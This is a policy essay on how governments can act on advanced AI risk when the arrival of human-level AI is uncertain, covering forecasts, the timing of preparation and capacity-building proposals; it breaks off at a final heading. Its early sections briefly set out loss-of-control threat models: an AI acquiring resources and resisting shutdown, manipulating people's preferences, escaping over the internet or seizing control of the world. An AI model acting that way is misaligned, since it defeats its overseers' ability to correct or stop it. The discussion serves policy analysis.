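# Government policy on advanced AI risk when human-level AI may be far off

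## What is the question, and is human-level AI still far off?

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than today's will harm a whole society or all of humanity. Three kinds of harm are discussed most often. People might use such a system to do damage, for example to design weapons or plan a coup (misuse). The system might act in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop (loss of control). Or it might give the few people who own it so much economic and military power that nobody else can check them (concentration of power). Government policy on these risks can range from research grants to outright bans. Governments have to choose most of these policies before anyone knows when, or whether, such systems will exist.

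Narrow AI does particular jobs, such as recognising images or planning routes. Human-level AI would match skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, including work it wasn't prepared for. Many researchers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the two terms are close enough to use interchangeably unless someone defines AGI differently. Superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all of that work. In their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) treat narrow and general AI as separate categories but acknowledge that this is a simplification. Their caveat was justified, since today's language models fit neither category.

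Loss of control needs the most explaining of the three harms. Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a Californian non-profit that studies AI risk), and Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden stock market fall that automated trading programs contributed to and nobody had intended. A more capable system with more freedom could do greater damage without being hostile. More resources help with almost any goal, and a system cannot pursue its goal once it is switched off, so a capable system has a reason to acquire resources and protect itself almost whatever its makers asked for. Choosing a safe goal is also hard. A machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains to make their preferences easy to satisfy.

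How much warning a government would get depends on how fast AI improves. In a "soft takeoff", AI outgrows human abilities slowly enough for people to keep correcting it; in a "hard takeoff", it gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a slow start does not rule out a fast finish, using a rule about bottlenecks from computer engineering. Suppose AI does part of the work of AI research almost instantly, and people still do a fraction *h* of it at the old speed. Research can then run at most 1/*h* times as fast as before. The limit is twice the old speed if people do half the work, and a hundred times if they do one hundredth of it. Officials might find a doubling manageable, even though much faster progress could be closer than it suggests.

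### A question from 2013

In November 2013 Chris Hallquist asked in a post on the forum LessWrong whether any policy to improve humanity's chances with AI was worth lobbying for. He thought human-level AI was probably a long way off, and he gave three reasons to doubt that anyone could do much in the meantime. First, it is hard to write good policy for a technology that does not exist. Second, it is hard to convince people that a distant problem deserves their effort. Third, the US government already funded work that it called "AI" and "nanotechnology", but the money went to things that might work soon, and hardly any went to human-level AI or molecular assemblers (proposed machines that would build products atom by atom).

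He was more hopeful about what governments could do later. Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency that year had persuaded him that people are bad at keeping secrets from a determined opponent. He also expected large organisations to reach human-level AI before small ones. He therefore thought a worried US government could probably find a hidden project, and could close it by citing national security. It might try to sabotage a foreign project, as with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, though perhaps not one in a country with nuclear weapons. He expected the main contest to be with American companies, which might lobby against a shutdown or move their AI work to Europe or South Korea. He called these ideas a hasty sketch and asked for better ones.

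In a reply that was better than the post, one commenter suggested taking problems in roughly the order they will arise, adjusted for how likely and how severe each one is. The commenter wrote that rules to stop a superintelligence from escaping over the internet in 2053 are no help if some country hands its nuclear launch systems to a stupid AI in 2023 and starts a war in 2024. This advice works even for someone with no idea when human-level AI will come, because it starts with the dangers that are already close.

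Another commenter thought AI research was impossible to control, because any reasonably bright person with a PC and an internet connection can write software. The commenter noted that a Commodore 64 with a disk drive and disks had cost about $2,200 in 2013 dollars, while a child could now learn to program on a $40 machine, and concluded that governments could not stop people from doing AI research in secret. Someone replied that some software needs a large team, and that every extra person who knows a secret may let it slip. So far the reply has held up better, at least for the most capable systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, ties recent progress to growing computing power and unprecedented capital investment, which a person working alone at home could not match.

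The most pessimistic reply was that AI policy is a bad idea, because politics would change beyond recognition before machines came close to running their own civilisation. On this view, planning for it in 2013 was like asking ancient Rome or Han China for a policy on nuclear weapons. The analogy works only if human-level AI is centuries away or if everything else changes first. Today's ministries and legislatures will very likely still exist in 2035.

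### What was on offer

The first version of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of proposals was available that year as an 82-page technical report with more than 250 references. Sotala wrote in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* that nobody had surveyed the field comprehensively before. The journal version groups the proposals for society as a whole into five categories: do nothing, fit AGI into existing institutions, regulate research, enhance people so that they can keep up with machines, or give up AGI research entirely.

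Some respected thinkers supported doing nothing. Scientists such as Steven Pinker and Gordon Moore thought AGI was remote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not waste on unlikely futures. The American judge Richard Posner took a middle position. He thought dedicated efforts could wait, but that it was worth gathering information in the meantime.

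Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that anyone who ignores the risk completely must be confident of at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it would pose no major risk, that hardly any useful work is possible yet, or that human extinction would not matter. They saw no grounds for confidence that AGI is remote, because experts disagreed so widely that expertise did not seem to help predict when it would arrive. By the same reasoning, nobody should be sure that AGI is near. They also thought early research could be useful because it might show that whole families of AI design are unsafe before companies have invested in them.

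They also compared AGI with asteroids. If a civilisation-threatening asteroid strikes once in 100,000 years, towards the high end of the estimates, the chance in any one century is about 0.1%, and people still consider the subject worth studying. AGI within a century seemed to them considerably more likely. The comparison is loose, because the arrival of AGI is not in itself a catastrophe. It also supports only inexpensive study, not a ban or a treaty.

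The proposals for regulation were fairly concrete. Yampolskiy wanted review boards for AGI research, modeled on the university boards that oversee medical studies, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk. Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty that would require states to regulate or suspend a line of research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern" about it. John McGinnis opposed regulating AGI at all and thought governments should pay for research into safe AGI instead.

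Sotala and Yampolskiy generally favoured regulation, mainly because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes, but they could not say which form of regulation would work. They did not expect regulation soon, since mainstream academics saw no serious threat. They also noted that a single country that refused to cooperate might undo the effort, and this problem would be most severe for relinquishment.

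Their survey gives one reason to doubt Hallquist's hope that governments could act later. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, had suggested that politicians might need an "AGI Sputnik", a visible achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. Human-level AI might follow soon after such an achievement, while a new kind of arms control treaty takes far longer to negotiate. If that is right, governments could become willing to act too late for some of the measures they would want.

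### The official view in 2016

The US National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. In its opening letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were very unlikely to show broad intelligence comparable to that of humans within the next 20 years, or by 2036. The council said general AI was "at least decades" away and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts, in a passage that MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes at length. The council also said that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

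The council reasoned that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near- and medium-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it said, the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If this is true, timelines hardly matter to policy, and Hallquist's problem mostly goes away. The claim is plausible for research and computer security, but much less plausible for anything that takes years to set up and costs a lot to maintain, because the case for starting early then depends on how soon the danger might come.

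Some of the public comments that MIRI collected support the idea of an overlap. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, thought that fears of superintelligence rested on false perceptions. But he also called AI safety research urgent and asked for funding to create a discipline of AI safety engineering. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wanted public money to go to the long-term problem early, rather than in reaction to serious harm.

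The council had also asked researchers how a government would notice general AI approaching. Some suggested looking for systems that handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that can do all the routine cleaning in a house. Others would look for a single method that replaces many specialised ones, or for learning that carries over from one problem to another. Large language models have since done much of what the last two answers describe. In an interview with *Wired* at about the same time, President Obama thought it somewhat prudent to watch for such benchmarks. He said a later generation could see general AI coming over three decades, or five, and work out what to do.

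### What forecasters expect now

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is called a timeline. Good timelines give probabilities over many years. A single date is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and the 2023 survey had about four times as many. Metaculus, a forecasting website, pools its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. The review by Sarma and colleagues is the most convenient guide to the other forecasts. They disclose that language models drafted most of the text and that they checked it themselves.

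| Who | What has to happen | Forecast made | Median or central date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2022 | 2060 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI Impacts survey | Same | 2023 | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | 2023 | 2116 (2164 in the 2022 survey) | Sarma and colleagues |
| Expert panel | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
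| Superforecasters | Same | April–May 2026 | 2047, on the same condition | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users | The site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | Early 2026 | About 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Some forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI companies | AGI, in varying senses | Early 2026 | Within one to four years | Sarma and colleagues |

(Frontier companies are those that build the most capable general models of their time.)

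The panel's experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is their median date only if that happens. Taken at face value, the two numbers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI before 2039, which falls to roughly 20% after accounting for the chance of no AGI this century. Combining a panel's medians this way is rough, but it shows that the experts are more cautious than the 2050 date suggests, though they still see a substantial chance of AGI by the late 2030s.

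Other forecasts start from hardware. The best-known model, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020, estimates how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and projects when that much will be available for training an AI system. Her original median was about 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, analysts who put more recent trends into such models get central dates around 2030. These dates are earlier because computing power and the efficiency of training methods both grew faster than she had assumed.

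### Why the dates are decades apart

People disagree partly because they are predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues separate when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when ordinary products use it and when it visibly changes the economy or the balance of power. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will first exist, while economists tend to forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity gains from electricity took two to four decades to show up across American manufacturing after factories first adopted it. That delay may be a poor guide to AI, which can spread much faster than wiring. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

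It also matters how demanding the definition of human-level AI is. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an expert survey first published in print in 2016, Müller and Bostrom (2025) asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The AI Impacts surveys use the same phrase for machines that outperform people at every task, which is much harder. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses a demanding target, AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive work. Metaculus needs criteria that somebody can check on a given day, which forces it towards narrower targets that are easier to reach.

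Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time it takes to deploy a technology after it works. Deployment is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the survey asked when all occupations would become *automatable*, and an occupation consists of tasks. Much of the gap seems to come from the wording. Even with the definition fixed, a different framing can shift the median by ten to fifteen years, so these dates are hard to interpret without the exact question.

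Differing definitions of human-level AI explain only part of the disagreement about how far off it is. People in the same organisations, with the same training and data, still reach very different conclusions.

### The case for soon and the case for late

Forecasts have mostly moved earlier. The Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the AI Impacts median dropped 13 years between two surveys a year apart. Recent measurements have also exceeded expectations. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be (in the working time of a human expert) before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level. At an 80% success rate, the best result was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey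 had closed, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks, which is less than one and a half doublings from the May result. These measurements cover only software tasks, and a model that does them very well can still fail at much of an office worker's other work.

Software matters more than other fields, though, because AI researchers write software. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They most often raised worries about concentrated power and fast progress out of public view. In February 2026 OpenAI described a new model as its first that had been "instrumental in creating itself".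 OpenAI was describing its own product, and a model that helps with AI research is still well short of automating it.

The case for long timelines also rests on evidence. Standard tests overstate what AI systems can do, because test questions leak into the training data and companies tune their models to score well. Leading tests often stop being informative within two years. Ability is also uneven. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and others scored models against a well-educated adult on ten kinds of mental ability. GPT-5 scored 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4, but had serious weaknesses in long-term memory. Progress could also stall if chips, credit or public patience run short, and AI research has been through such "winters" before. Field and colleagues found that academic researchers doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the companies, who see the newest systems first but also have a stake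 in the answer.

Old forecasts give a further reason for doubt. Predictions of AGI have tended to fall 15 to 25 years ahead of when they were made, though the record behind that finding is small. The survey figure that the White House quoted in 2016 was 2040, researchers in 2023 said 2047, and the expert panel in 2026 said 2050. Each date was 24 years away. This may be a coincidence, and the 2022 survey does not fit the pattern, since its date was 38 years away. But forecasts that stay the same distance away as time passes seem to reflect habit more than measurement, so it would be unwise to take much comfort or alarm from them.

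None of this settles when human-level AI will arrive, but it does mean that a government can no longer simply assume Hallquist's premise, which was reasonable enough in 2013. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, the policies that participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. Sarma and colleagues would ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive. The question for a government is therefore what to do when human-level AI could arrive in three years or in thirty. Three years from now falls inside the window that some company leaders give, and thirty years from now is only a little beyond the expert panel's median.

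## Does it pay to act before the danger is near?

A government that cannot tell whether human-level AI is three years away or thirty will know more if it waits, and will avoid criticism for spending money on a speculative risk, but it will also lose some of its options. People who study technology have argued since at least 1980 about how to weigh these benefits against the lost options.

### Collingridge's dilemma

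In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that people can easily change a technology early on, but seldom know then what harm they need to prevent. By the time the harm is obvious, other industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it means changing them as well. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats this as another version of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to develop faster than the law.

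Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, discusses Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Now the damage is obvious, but change is slow and expensive.

Collingridge's advice was to stop trying to predict and instead make decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage and are easy to reverse. He equated this with keeping future options open. The advice gets less attention than it should. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his thinking.

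Croy raised a strong objection to the advice to keep options open. Flexibility costs money, and someone who can't predict a technology's effects can't work out how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have put a price on monitoring the air for car exhaust. Every decision also opens some options and closes others, so the advice helps only if you have some idea which options you will want. Croy concluded that some prediction is unavoidable. He also thought it is usually possible, because what we know about most technologies falls somewhere between knowing nothing and knowing only when it is too late.

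The record since 1980 is better than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. Collingridge considered nuclear power its clearest case, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts the projected deaths from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 at zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon afterwards and is projected to kill 4,000 more through cancer, while American coal plants caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Governments did eventually clean up cars too, even though they had first let millions of dirty ones onto the roads.

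According to the article, control has worked best where people already understood how the harm came about, where engineers could build precautions into equipment and routines, or where the risk came from research itself. It has worked worst with new kinds of harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with capabilities that are broad and hard to define. General-purpose AI looks hard to control on all these counts. One advantage it shares with nuclear power and civil aviation is that a small number of technically competent organisations run the most powerful systems. But catching up late, as governments did with cars, is good enough only if the damage in the meantime can be repaired, and the damage from losing control of an AI system may not be repairable.

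### Which work should come first?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the question easier to answer by asking it separately for different kinds of work. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) He gave one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

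Several things favour an early start:

- **Course setting.** If people are heading in the wrong direction, it is better to find out before they have gone far.
- **Self-improvement.** A skill, a working organisation or political influence is worth more to someone who has longer to use it.
- **Growth.** Work that attracts money or people can multiply. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
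- **Serial depth.** Some work has to happen in sequence, as with the storeys of a skyscraper, and adding more people at the end does not speed it up much.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, since the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most. He thought specific research done in 2014 might easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. So he thought people should start by building up money, skills and influence, which they can use on whatever the problem turns out to be, and leave most of the detailed technical work for later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes the subject academically respectable.

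The same reasoning applies fairly well to governments. Hiring people who understand AI is a form of self-improvement, and it will be useful whatever kind of AI arrives. Nearsightedness is a serious problem, though, when a government writes a detailed safety standard for a machine nobody has built.

Ord was writing when a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, and he assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. A year later, his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that if the date is uncertain, only people working now can prepare for the possibility that AI arrives early, while many others will have a chance to prepare for a later arrival. If AI comes early, people will have done little work in total on making it safe, so each extra piece of work counts for more.

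This depends on diminishing returns. Suppose nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of a hundred. Cotton-Barratt reasoned that each doubling of effort then adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher therefore matters a hundred times more in the smaller field. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L, for later):

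value of S-work ÷ value of L-work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how well people can aim their work at it today, and *r* is the total work done on it by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable as preparing for later AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely.

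He also built a second model that errs in the opposite direction. In it, work attracts further work and the total grows exponentially until AI arrives, so effort on the later scenario has more time to multiply. The ratio is then p(S)/p(L) times the ratio of past work on L to past work on S. The median estimates were 0.22 and 3, which give 0.66, so preparing for late AI was about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models and leaned weakly towards more work on early scenarios. The estimates were very rough. Each *r* estimate came from one of five people, and using the lowest instead of the median lowers the first model's ratio from 3.3 to about 0.5.

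The forecasts have changed a good deal since 2015. Interpolating between the expert panel's dates in the previous section gives a p(S)/p(L) of roughly 0.7, not 0.22. If nothing else had changed, both models would now favour preparing for early AI, by about ten to one and two to one. But many more people now work on AI risk, and many of them already expect early AI.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), also published by Forethought, Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines this as AI that could seize control of the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He warns ministers against picking whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because experts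 also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Ord also thinks the uncertainty probably won't clear up until AI is already transforming the world, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

Ord wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, but he gives nearly the opposite advice to specialists in AI risk, who he suspects may be neglecting slow projects. He thinks there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results still keeps about 80% of its expected value.

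Saving resources for later has its own risks. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a quantitative study for philanthropists, favoured spending more now. It listed the FTX Foundation among the funders with a crucial role, and that foundation lost its money when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022.

### What does a five-year delay cost?

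This example uses round numbers for illustration. A government can build a protective capacity, such as a team that can test powerful AI systems for dangerous abilities. Building it takes *L* = 4 years. The government can start now or in *d* = 5 years, so the team will be ready in year 4 or year 9.

The delay matters only if dangerous AI arrives between those two dates. If it arrives before year 4, the team isn't ready in either case, and if it arrives after year 9, the team is ready in both. Suppose the chance of arrival is the same every year, at a rate *h*. The probability that AI has not arrived by year *t* is exp(−*ht*), so the probability that it arrives during the gap is

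exp(−*hL*) − exp(−*h*(*L* + *d*))

| Average wait for AI | Arrives before year 4 | Arrives in years 4 to 9 | Arrives after year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years (*h* = 1/40) | 9.5% | 10.6% | 79.9% |
| 10 years (*h* = 1/10) | 33.0% | 26.4% | 40.7% |

If starting early costs an extra $1 billion, it pays for itself when the loss it prevents in the middle column exceeds $1 billion divided by the probability. That threshold is about $9.4 billion with a 40-year average wait and $3.8 billion with a 10-year wait. For a rule that costs the economy $100 billion, the thresholds are about $940 billion and $380 billion.

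The timeline matters less here than the cost of the measure. Cutting the average wait from 40 years to 10 lowers the bar by a factor of about 2.5, whereas choosing the expensive measure over the cheap one raises it by a factor of 100. Two officials who disagree sharply about when AI will arrive could therefore still agree to pay for the testing team. Shorter timelines do not always strengthen the case. The probability in the middle column peaks at about 29% when the average wait is around six years, and falls to 12% when it is two years, because AI then usually arrives before the team is ready.

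The model leaves out several important things. One is that a government learns while it waits, and may build something better in year 5 than it could today. If Ord's pessimistic figure applied, and early work were worth a tenth as much, the bar for the cheap measure would rise to $94 billion or $38 billion. But some learning comes only from doing the work, and an agency that has never tested an AI system won't learn much about testing by waiting.

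Mistakes can also be hard to reverse. A bad rule keeps costing money after the first $100 billion, because companies adapt to it, some of them profit from it, and legislatures are slow to repeal it. It is much easier to disband a testing team that turns out to be unnecessary.

The chance of arrival probably isn't constant from year to year either. Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, that peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030. That forecast implies about a 50% chance of arrival before a four-year programme started now could finish. By contrast, someone who is sure that nothing dangerous will happen before 2040 should see no harm in waiting until 2031 to start the programme.

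### Which policies depend on the date?

Sarma and colleagues consider the same choice in their RAND review, which language models mostly drafted and humans reviewed. They begin with the usual argument for planning around short timelines. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the results could be terrible. If the government prepares and the technology doesn't arrive until 2050, it has only acquired some experts and testing facilities earlier than it needed them.

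They then give the case against relying too heavily on this argument. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. Premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and hinder defensive uses of AI. People tend to underestimate these drawbacks because nobody can count the inventions that were never attempted. The argument also has no clear limit, since one can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe it might prevent.

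Sarma and colleagues separate policies that depend on when transformative AI arrives from those that do not. A robust policy is worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or by some route nobody expects. They put technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, the tracking of trends and forums for international coordination in this group. A timeline-contingent policy makes sense only for some arrival dates. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if transformative AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense if it isn't. Because doing nothing rarely feels like a bet, people don't always notice that waiting also depends on an assumption about the date.

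Export controls on AI chips are an example of a contingent policy. Ord thinks they may well have backfired by 2035, because China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. A government that expected transformative AI by 2030 might reasonably accept that risk.

Looking only for robust policies has a drawback, though, because a policy that does tolerably well in every scenario may not be the best choice in any of them. Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late AI rather than a single strategy for both. The summary of the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists choosing the plan that minimises regret as a common mistake. A government can sensibly start with robust policies because they are easy to justify, but it may still need some contingent ones.

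Sarma and colleagues also want different policies to respond to different evidence. Security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do before any company releases them. A model that can help design a pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists. Support for research, skills and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts, because these take years to mature and repeatedly stopping and restarting is costly.

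Labour policy can largely wait until effects on wages and employment are visible. But expanded unemployment insurance or retraining takes years to legislate and set up, so governments have to put the necessary laws and administrative systems in place before the job losses begin. As with the four-year lead time in the example, this limits how long they can wait for evidence.

Sarma and colleagues would use AI test results as occasions to reconsider policy, but they stop short of recommending automatic triggers. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests whose designers expected them to last for years, and no single result changed policy very much. Sarma and colleagues would revisit any plan that assumes a long timeline if, for example, AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or had automated more than half of AI research.

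### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the most ambitious case for building capacity early. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend freely on being able to regulate well later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. (They mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.)
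2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so it has to begin before the technology exists.

In a shorter version, Bullock (2026) asks readers to accept only "some possibility" within about 15 years, which many more people would grant.

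The fourth assumption best answers Hallquist's 2013 doubts. A government has to find scarce experts, set up secure ways to test systems and share information, and draft legal powers that are flexible but lawful. If it starts only when the dangers are unmistakable, it will probably have missed the best time to act. Institutions are also bad at noticing fast growth. Winter and Bullock recall that for more than a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

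The proposed measures don't require a government to know what human-level AI will look like. They are mostly ways to gather information, hire people and keep AI companies secure from theft. Their proponents think they would cost the companies very little, and taxpayers would bear the expense. Preparation of this kind also suits people who disagree about what should happen next, since those who expect a huge state-run AI project and those who dread one should both want competent officials.

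The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost any amount of money, work or political capital to build this kind of capacity. They argue that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure "a thousand times over in expectation", even if it had a 95% chance of being a waste.

Suppose the measure costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working. To break even, it has to be worth $20 billion if it works. If $100 trillion is at stake (a little less than the world economy produces in a year), it only has to reduce the chance of losing that sum by 0.02 percentage points, which seems easy. For the benefit to be a thousand times the cost, the reduction has to be 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a hiring programme. But this figure depends on the assumed stakes, and falls to 0.2 points if they are a hundred times higher.

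Sarma and colleagues warned that once the stakes are high enough, the calculation favours any policy one puts into it, including policies that contradict each other. A minister therefore can't use it to decide whether to spend the next billion on testing AI systems, on vaccines or on securing data centres.

Winter and Bullock limit the claim to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, and they count lost innovation as a serious harm. The claim depends heavily on these limits, because without them the same arithmetic would also support expensive bans and licensing schemes. But even the measures that remain compete for limited resources. Political capital that a government uses on one AI bill is not available for the next. Experts are also scarce. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that the American and European governments struggle to fill AI posts, and that better funding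 is necessary but not sufficient.

Croy's complaint about Collingridge applies here too, since even people who want more options must decide which ones are worth paying for. The essay makes a good case for spending much more than governments do now, but the case for spending without limit is weak, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

### Objections from both sides

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology, favours "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards, and companies would not need approval for new products. Winter and Bullock take the historical case for this seriously. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing smoke from other fuels. They also think the American government was right to leave the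 early internet mostly alone.

Winter and Bullock reply that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If transformative AI has military uses on that scale, some regulation will come, and companies will be better off if competent officials write it. A frightened, unprepared government is likely to regulate more harshly. The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited, because Thierer could accept controls on weapons and still oppose controls on a general technology with thousands of harmless uses. But Winter and Bullock only need to show that *some* oversight will be necessary, and it is hard to believe both that AI will transform the world and that existing law already covers everything.

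Supporters of the precautionary principle raise the opposite objection. In its strictest form, the principle forbids an activity until its backers can show that it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. They look more favorably on the EU's version, which weighs the downsides of acting against those of not acting. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that a ban in democracies would leave the research to authoritarian states. This reply is fair, but it also weakens their own spending argument, which multiplies a small probability by an enormous stake in the same way.

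They are also sceptical of "anticipatory governance", which relies on officials to foresee a technology's path and regulate in advance. Governments have a poor record at this, and early rules are hard to change. They argue that even people who want strict regulation should support capacity-building, because an international ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

A precautionary critic has a better answer than the ones the essay discusses, based on Collingridge's argument that technologies become harder to control as people come to depend on them. If AI development continues at full speed while the government trains its inspectors, their advice may be too expensive to follow by the time they are ready. Radical optionality preserves the government's ability to regulate, but it does little to keep the technology easy to change. How much this matters depends on whether a few years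 of unrestricted development would have irreversible effects, which the essay does not settle.

Other critics worry that government agencies with new powers might look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede this danger but rely on elected politicians to oversee the agencies, and add that the powers to test models and hire experts are hard to abuse. A reader of Bullock's shorter version raised a more practical problem. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices much of the technology industry, was no longer politically independent, and the reader thought this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff there. If so, a capacity that takes four years to build could disappear after one election, a risk that the worked example also omits.

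Governments would still need to prepare under the best-known proposals for private regulators, from Dean Ball and from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. These proposals need a capable public office to license and supervise the regulators.

Winter and Bullock worry most about the objection that a government might use stronger powers over AI to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They point to the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But a government might need the same powers to stop a dangerous AI system quickly. They accept that there is no clean solution, so they left broader emergency powers off their list.

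## What can governments do now to learn what AI companies are building?

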